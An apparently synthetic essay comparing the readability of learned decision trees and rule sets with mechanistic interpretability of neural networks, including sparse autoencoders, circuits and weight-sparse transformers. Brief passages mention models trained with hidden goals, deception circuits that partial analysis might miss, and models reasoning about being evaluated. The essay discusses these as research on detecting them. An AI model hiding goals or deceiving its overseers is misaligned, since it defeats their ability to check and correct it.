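# What the readability of decision trees and rule sets teaches about interpreting neural networks

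## Decision trees, rule sets and the study of neural network internals

In machine learning, a program derives a procedure from examples, so a person doesn't have to write it. This procedure, called a model, takes a description of a case, such as a patient's symptoms or the opening of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Much of the current work is on neural networks, which store what they learn as a very large collection of unlabeled numbers.

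People tried to read learned models long before that. From around 1980, researchers wrote programs that learned decision trees and sets of IF-THEN rules, forms they favoured largely because a person could read them. Readers often understood the results less well than the programs' builders had assumed. People disagree about whether this history holds any lesson for neural networks.

### Learning a tree from examples

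A decision tree classifies a case by a sequence of tests. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the class. Shapiro's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), illustrated this with the toy problem of whether to use an umbrella. The three attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the person is sheltered, and whether the person is already soaked. They give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible situations, and "use" is the right class only when the weather is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked.

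Shapiro's tree came from ID3, a program that J. R. Quinlan had developed by 1979 from the Concept Learning System of Hunt, Marin and Stone (1966). Its core is a short recursive procedure. If all the examples in a group belong to the same class, the program makes a leaf. Otherwise it picks one attribute, splits the group by that attribute's values, and repeats the procedure on each subgroup.

What remains is how to pick the attribute. In its standard form ID3 takes the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the class, with entropy as the measure: zero bits when a group has a single class, one bit when two classes are evenly mixed. Over the 12 umbrella situations the entropy is about 0.41 bits. A split on weather brings the average down to 0.27, while a split on shelter or on being soaked brings it down only to 0.33, so weather goes at the top. Only the wet branch is still mixed, and there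 the two remaining attributes tie. Shapiro's tree takes shelter first:

```
weather
   dry       ->  do not use
   blustery  ->  do not use
   wet       ->  sheltered?
                    yes  ->  do not use
                    no   ->  soaked?
                                yes  ->  do not use
                                no   ->  use
```

For large files of examples, ID3 adds an outer loop. It grows a tree from a small random sample, checks that tree against all the other examples, adds some of the misclassified ones to the sample and grows a new tree, repeating until no example is misclassified. Sometimes two examples have the same value for every attribute but belong to different classes, which Shapiro called a clash. A clash means that the attributes are inadequate or that whoever supplied the examples made a mistake. The final tree is guaranteed to be correct only if the examples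 cover every possible case, as they do here. Otherwise, it is an informed conjecture that a new case may refute.

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is also a rule, so the umbrella tree can be written as five rules. One is "IF the weather is wet AND the person is not sheltered AND not soaked, THEN use the umbrella". The other four all end in "do not use", so the five can be shortened to this rule followed by "otherwise, do not use". The shorter version is a rule list, in which order matters because the first rule that matches decides the answer. The rules in a rule set have no order, and several may match at once. For example, "IF soaked THEN do not use" and "IF wet AND not sheltered THEN use" both apply to someone standing drenched in the rain. These rules disagree, so a rule set also needs a method of settling conflicts, such as a weighted vote, and a reader who understands every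 rule but overlooks that method can still get the answer wrong.

### Why the output had to be readable

Ryszard Michalski, whose 1983 theory treated learning from examples as a search through symbolic descriptions, made readability a formal requirement. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), he postulated that the descriptions a program learns should "bear similarity to human knowledge representations" and considered this crucial.

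There was also a practical motive for readability, since many of these programs were meant to supply the contents of expert systems. Donald Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined an expert system as a "knowledge-based source of advice and explanation", and Shapiro likewise required such a system to justify its decisions to the user on demand. These systems were hard to fill with knowledge because experts are poor at describing their own reasoning. By Shapiro's account, builders who interviewed experts considered one working rule per person per day adequate progress. Experts can readily supply examples, though, and a program like ID3 can turn examples into rules. If those rules were unreadable, the system could not use them to explain its advice.

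To illustrate what could go wrong, Shapiro cited the Hoogovens hot strip mill, where productivity fell abruptly in 1975 after a highly automated control system was installed. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, held back until something was clearly wrong, and then intervened too late, so output dropped below that of plants with traditional controls. This is a single secondhand anecdote, and the automation was not a learned tree, but it explains why Shapiro's thesis set the demanding standard of "brain-compatible", meaning that a person must be able both to understand the representation and to check it mentally against any given case.

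### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Shapiro's standard combines two requirements, and later writers have used the word "interpretable" to cover still more. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate three of its meanings. They define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random. Under this definition, which follows earlier work by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, an experimenter can measure understanding, for example by giving someone the umbrella tree, describing a few situations and counting the errors.

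Agreement with prior knowledge is a separate property, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call justifiability. They count a model as more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's existing knowledge. Their example is a model that predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this model without error, even though basic knowledge of weather is enough reason to reject it.

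They use "plausibility" to mean how likely a user is to accept a model as satisfactory or right. It is subjective, so the only way to measure it is to ask people. They discuss some rules that a program had learned about the quality of living in cities. Users gave high ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of living for hosts of the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to one that predicted it for cities with at least 22 companies or organisations and at least one record made there. Both rules are easy to apply, and both could reflect a real correlation. One leaf of the umbrella tree, the instruction to leave the umbrella shut once soaked, is also easy to apply, but some readers will find it implausible.

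None of these three definitions covers faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is rarely an issue with a small tree, because the tree is itself the computation. It becomes important when the explanation is separate from the model, for instance when a simple tree stands in for a complicated model. A common check on a stand-in is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. High fidelity can be misleading, because a stand-in can match the original's outputs without computing them the same way. A stand-in for the umbrella tree that always outputs "no umbrella" matches it in 11 of the 12 situations, a fidelity of 92 per cent, but contains none of its three tests.

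There is also the matter of how much of a model a person has to take in. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. For trees this splits in two, since the whole tree may be far larger than the path that any one case follows. A balanced tree of yes-or-no tests with 1,024 leaves needs ten tests to classify a case, but it contains 1,023 tests for anyone who wants to read all of it. (Lipton, with size in mind, declined to call trees and rule systems intrinsically interpretable.)

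Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton cautioned that in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. The weight is easy to describe in either case, but relying on that description is unsafe without knowing the rest of the model.

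### How researchers read a neural network

A rule-based program can display the rule it has just applied, and the medical expert system MYCIN had an explanation facility in the 1970s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that modern language models have no such rule to display. The people who build a network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what it has learned. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

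The smallest unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights. In the simplest case, a neuron corresponds to one concept. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and whose manipulation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. The activation pattern is a correlation, while the effect of manipulating the neuron is evidence that the rest of the network uses its signal. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated, which is called polysemanticity.

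Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one concept. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images containing a curve. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate per neuron. A feature can differ from a neuron because it is usually a direction in that space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. The point's distance along that direction gives the feature's strength.

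In superposition, features are represented by directions that need not line up with neurons and can outnumber them. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings. Two neurons can therefore carry three features, provided that few are present at once. However, neither neuron has a meaning of its own, since the first takes part in all three features and the second in two. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

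A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller-purpose network, which researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, often four to eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ by adding up one learned direction for each non-zero entry, in proportion to that entry. Training minimises

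$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code sparser. For the two-neuron layer above, a successful autoencoder would learn the three directions and turn the activations (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0).

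That formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or another language model has to name each feature by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. The name is a guess, and can be plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues caution that many features that autoencoders extract may not affect the network's behaviour.

Features and neurons describe what a network represents at one place. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out some behaviour. The standard small example comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention heads to move information between positions in the row. Given the sequence A B C A B, a transformer tends to predict C. In a two-layer model, researchers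 traced this behaviour to two heads. The earlier head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, the later head, called the induction head, attends to the position that holds this information, and the model predicts C.

This is a neat story, and the way to test it is by intervention. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods along this line, between those that only observe a network and those that alter it to see what changes. The crudest alteration is ablation, which sets a component's activations to zero or to their average. Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces them with activations recorded on a different input. To test the earlier head, one could run the model on A D C A B, where the first B is missing, copy that head's output into the run on A B C A B, and see how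 far the probability of C falls. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a score such as the probability of the right token, and $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the replacement activations. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit has replacement activations. Researchers often call a circuit faithful when it passes both tests. In the two-layer model, ablation supported the story about the heads.

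Comprehensibility is harder to carry over from trees, because nobody can work through a large network by hand. The nearest equivalent that Barez and colleagues propose is to have people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and compare their accuracy. They also note that published work focuses more on how understandable an explanation looks than on its faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

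The history of trees and rules suggests three rival lessons for this research, all still to be tested. The first is that labelling features and circuits will not be enough to understand a network, because people often failed to understand models made entirely of readable parts. The second is that a model has to be constrained to be readable from the start, because explanations produced after training cannot make it readable. The third is that networks differ so much from trees and rules, both in how they hold information and in how freely researchers can experiment on them, that this history offers little evidence about whether networks can be understood.

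## The view that the record of trees and rules is a warning

The case for reading this history as a warning is an argument from an easy case to a hard one. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. A decision tree is fully visible, its tests have names that people already use, and it is tiny beside a modern network.
2. People still often failed to understand trees and rule sets.
3. Researchers were slow to notice, because they judged understanding by proxy measures, above all the size of the model.
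4. Neural networks are harder on every count. Researchers see the relevant parts only through imperfect tools, the names are guesses, the models are vastly larger, and the field again relies on proxies.
5. If full visibility, familiar names and small size did not guarantee understanding, weaker versions of them cannot guarantee it either.

It follows that readable features and circuits should not, by themselves, count as an understanding of the network.

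This argument is a reconstruction. Each author below defends part of it, but none draws a conclusion about circuits from the record of trees. Lipton comes closest because he compares trees directly with neural networks, but he wrote in 2016, four years before the research programme on circuits took shape.

### The evidence about trees and rules

Lipton argues that people can disagree about how long it should reasonably take to step through a model, but only by a few orders of magnitude, because human capacities are so limited. Models can grow far beyond that range, so a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The warning depends on this point, that a model's form does not settle whether anyone can understand it.

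The same argument also counts against premise 4, that networks are harder in every way. Lipton thought networks had some advantages over linear models. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and these can be hard to interpret, whereas a network can use raw inputs whose meaning is clear.

He argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone who offers an explanation after training should state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose. He worried about explanations that people tune until they satisfy an audience, and compared them to university officials attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination.

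The complaint about proxies is older. In 2000, some two decades after ID3, Michael Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who quote him, add that a later review by Alex Freitas found several drawbacks in using size as the single measure of interpretability. They suggest that the habit arose because learning programs need a bias towards simple models anyway, since a complicated model tends to fit accidents in its training examples. Researchers were therefore already keeping models small, and it was easy to assume that this made them comprehensible too. In 2019, Fürnkranz and colleagues thought that many researchers still took the interpretability of rules for granted, and their survey of users found no strong preference for short rules.

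All this supports premise 3, about proxies, much better than premise 2, about failure. Lipton reports no experiment, and Pazzani argued that the experiments were missing. If nobody measured whether readers understood a model, some readers may have understood it.

Firmer evidence shows that a tree can mislead even a reader who applies it correctly. People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path that the case followed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) collects results showing that such paths can contain arbitrarily many irrelevant tests. Even the umbrella tree has this fault. For someone who is soaked and unsheltered in wet weather, the path gives three reasons to leave the umbrella shut, but being soaked is enough on its own. A reader could apply this tree correctly in all 12 situations and still be wrong about why it made a decision.

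### Are networks harder on every count?

Size is the easy part of premise 4. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while the umbrella tree fits on eight lines.

Small trees and neural networks differ in visibility. Someone who reads a small tree has seen all of it, while someone who interprets a network may have examined only part. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that analyses 30 per cent of a network's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers always state which part they searched, such as only the components that an automatic method scored in the top tenth for influence on the output. They also warn that a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour on the test examples and still leave out rare cases or redundant pathways.

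Sparse autoencoders also rely on a proxy, as Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers wanted interpretable concepts, which nobody can define precisely. They used sparsity as a stand-in because it has an exact mathematical definition, so a program can optimise it. Nanda called this a "very important and weird logical leap". The directions that the method finds are often interpretable, but not always. Sparsity is a proxy much like the number of leaves in a tree, although researchers at least had a reason for choosing it, since most concepts are irrelevant to most text.

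The best evidence that networks are hard to read for reasons other than size comes from very small ones. Several teams have studied networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock or following one rotation with another. The task has an exact mathematical description, and the researchers could inspect every weight. As Barez and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks had learned an algorithm based on representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that make up a group. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covers them. Specialists with full access to a tiny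 network had to revise a careful explanation twice, as we would expect if the warning is right. But they did find the errors, and each account improved on the last.

### The critics of circuit research

Stephen Casper made the most detailed early case against treating circuits as understanding in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts from 2023. He thought researchers chose flattering examples. Papers featured striking synthetic images that strongly activated a neuron, while the images for randomly chosen neurons were much less clear. Researchers also favoured toy tasks whose algorithm a person could guess beforehand, and their methods needed so much expert labour that they might never scale. Above all, the work had given engineers no competitive tools for finding and fixing faults.

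Casper also gave a reason to distrust a circuit that appears to work. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues showed that one can "train" a network just by deleting the parameters that don't help with a task. A search for a subnetwork that performs some behaviour may therefore produce one even if the full network doesn't work that way. He proposed judging an explanation by whether people can use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, control the model through guided edits, or replace it with a simpler program. Still, he thought studies of curve detectors and of modular addition (clock arithmetic) left little room for doubt.

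Casper's complaint about useful tools is now somewhat out of date. In the interview, Nanda described a later exercise in which researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a language model and had several teams look for it. Most teams found it, and the first to finish had used a sparse autoencoder. One exercise with a few teams is weak evidence about the tool, but it is the kind of test Casper had asked for.

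Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go much further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. They argue that networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak non-linear connections and properties that appear only at scale. In their view, it is as misguided to explain an AI model by starting from its neurons and circuits as it would be for meteorologists to forecast the weather by following molecules.

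Their strongest argument is about compression. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Reducing terabytes of weights to that length means shrinking the description at least a billionfold. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Any summary this short would also omit the rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

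Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results from interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to a very different kind in another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, but the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will not succeed.

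The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short and complete account of a whole model, but it does not rule out short accounts of particular behaviours. A very large tree may have no short summary, yet the path behind any one of its decisions can be short. Researchers have to find out case by case whether the behaviours that matter for safety have similarly compact explanations in a network.

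Hendrycks and Hiscott do not use the history of decision trees. The closest they come is citing a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Hinton's point was that such rules don't exist for hard problems. The warning from trees is that people may not understand the rules even when they do exist. The two points are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

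### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that researchers should test understanding directly, for example with the kind of prediction test that Barez and colleagues propose. This conclusion would hold even if premise 2 were weakened from "often failed" to "sometimes failed", because one clear case is enough to show that readable parts do not guarantee understanding. The test has to be direct because researchers relied on model size for years without checking what it measured (premise 3). The test would still be necessary if premise 4 were false and networks were as easy to read as trees, but their greater difficulty makes skipping it a worse mistake. Someone who rejects premise 2 altogether still has to answer Pazzani, who asked for evidence that the proxy worked.

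The five premises do not establish the strong conclusion that the attempt to understand networks through their features and circuits will fail. They show that visibility, names and small size do not guarantee understanding, but people might still reach it with additional help. The strong conclusion needs at least two more premises. The first is that whatever kept people from understanding trees has no remedy in networks. The history gives this little support, because some of the faults look fixable. A program can strip irrelevant tests from a path, and Shapiro responded to unreadable trees by having experts split the problem into named sub-problems. The second is that partial understanding is worthless, so anything short of a complete account counts as failure.

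Hendrycks and Hiscott try to supply the first of these from the theory of complex systems, and for the second they point to the risk in rare cases. A critic who wants the strong conclusion also takes on a heavy burden of proof. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to a different critic, argues that a critic has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference in the vast majority of possible futures, not just describe some in which it fails to improve safety.

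### Replies to Hendrycks and Hiscott

The most direct reply is in a footnote to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) name the essay and reject its charge that the field is reductionist. They point out that mechanisms in the sciences contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is uniquely correct. Looking for mechanisms therefore does not require starting at the lowest level. This answers the charge of reductionism but does not address the compression argument.

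In his interview, Nanda answered the same objection as put by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that nobody would explain the Second World War with particle physics. Nanda replied that analogies are easy to make, and offered an opposing one, that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet cell biology underlies many cancer treatments. He also argued that the two cases differ in substance, because no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas a model sometimes has a direction in its activations for something quite abstract, possibly even for whether a statement is true.

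That observation also narrows the disagreement between the two camps. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and features are usually such patterns too. The camps still disagree mainly about whether it is worth tracing how these patterns produce one another.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the broader claim that nobody can achieve interpretability in any meaningful sense. He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists have not given up. This does little to answer the warning from trees. A decision tree is also a closed, deterministic system that people built, and the warning starts from the claim that this did not make trees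 easy to understand. Potts, who works on interpretability himself, also concedes that he still cannot cite a success story in AI safety.

The strongest reply comes from Nanda, who in effect accepts much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about complexity but denies that partial understanding is worthless. He told 80,000 Hours that the ambition to understand models fully "hasn't really panned out", and that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, though he doubts that any other method will either. He still rejects the conclusion that the field should shrink. He now sees "a high chance this is a medium big deal", because monitoring a model or investigating a suspicious incident does not require complete understanding.

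Nanda's team has since acted on this view. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards work that it can check on measurable tasks. That may bring back the old problem if success on a task becomes the next proxy for understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this worry about tools that translate a model's activations into plain language, and says that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Such a tool could be helpful even if it reported that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activations contained nothing of the kind.

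## The view that readability must be built into the model

A tool that describes a model's activations in plain language is separate from the model, so someone has to check that its descriptions match the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid this problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Her position implies that people struggled with learned trees because the programs that grew them did little to make them readable. On this view, the remedy is to constrain the model while it learns. The historical precedent is Shapiro's structured induction, in which experts named the sub-problems before the program learned anything.

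### Why learned trees grew so large

ID3 chooses one test at a time and never revises an earlier choice. Suppose the right class is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Splitting on either switch alone doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the class. If an irrelevant third attribute happens to match the class slightly better than chance in the examples, ID3 puts that attribute at the top and then has to repeat both switch tests under each of its two values. The resulting tree has eight leaves, although four would be enough.

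Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, blames this kind of search for the poor reputation of trees. She says that C4.5 (Quinlan's successor to ID3) and CART, a similar program from 1984, might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Those numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. Her alternative is to search for the model $f$ that minimises errors and size together:

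$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ misclassifies}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the increase in error rate one would accept to make the model one unit smaller. If size is counted in leaves and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the umbrella tree scores 0.05, because it has five leaves and makes no errors. A single leaf that always outputs "do not use" scores 0.083 + 0.01 = 0.093, so the tree has the lower, better score. If $\lambda$ is 0.03, the single leaf is better, with a score of 0.113 against 0.15 for the tree.

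Finding the best model under this formula is a hard computational problem, but a program called CORELS can do it for some rule lists. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found a three-rule list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by US courts and based on more than 130 factors. She points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

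### The case against explaining a model afterwards

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, one could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

A model can reproduce another model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS.

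This argument works best against stand-in models. A circuit consists of the network's own parts, and an account of one part of a computation can be incomplete without being false. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out what matters. In her example, an image classifier's saliency map is nearly the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

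Rudin argues that the usual defence of black boxes, that readable models are less accurate, is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

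Matching COMPAS with three rules does not show that three rules can match a large network. Rudin suspects that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

Her theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this is to be expected when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes complicated models generalise badly, so analysts turn to simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. She also argues that Leo Breiman, a co-inventor of CART, was wrong to conclude from CART's mediocre accuracy that trees in general are mediocre predictors. Programs can now find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes.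 The essay restates arguments from her group's earlier work, so it adds little independent evidence.

Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce accuracy applies to noisy problems. Whether someone will be arrested in the next two years is noisy because two people with identical records can have different outcomes, whereas a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin counts both vision and language as non-noisy, and accepts that enormously complex networks dominate them. Her argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a readable language model would be as accurate as a complex one.

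### Networks with most of their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what a model loses when readability is built into it. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in an ordinary, "dense" network can have thousands of connections. When each neuron has only a few, it is harder for the network to spread one concept across many neurons.

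Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps shrinks over roughly the first half of training. The zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can come back if it grows large enough.

To find circuits, the researchers use 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. A pruning program learns an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the row of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. The program looks for the smallest set of nodes that still achieves a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The researchers measure a circuit's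 size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and copies a "value" from wherever they match. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
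3. At the end of the string the query is constant, so the head always attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Freezing the rest of the network preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit's nodes from the intact network badly damaged it. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. With so few connections, someone could plausibly have found this mechanism without choosing the task first.

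Another circuit provides better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. The task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and applies a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so this account implies that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

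### What the evidence of readability rests on

Gao and colleagues' main quantitative result is that circuits in a sparse model are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability".

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one task the advantage was slight and some sparse models had none. Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that should not exist, one that continues a sentence such as "when Leo ran" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Ramanujan's result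 about deleting parameters had already suggested this could happen.

In another experiment, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right. Such a circuit is small and readable but does not describe what the full model does.

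Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero rather than to their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. As Drori says, the results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They still leave the 16-fold figure in some doubt, because nobody knows whether it would hold under a stricter method of extracting circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide some evidence that doesn't depend on circuit size. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed a single weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. To test the description on new text, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. If the description is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and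 restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The gap is large, and it held up when a different language model wrote the descriptions. Even so, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Some of them may have a role that a short test on nearby tokens can't express. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

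If the constraint is what helps, applying it during training may matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that image models pruned after training had slightly larger circuits than the original model at equal fidelity. This fits Rudin's view, but the comparison is loose because those models lost only 70 to 90 per cent of their weights, whereas Gao's sparsest models have lost 99.9 per cent.

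### The cost, and two ways around it

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but it needs more compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. The team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later.

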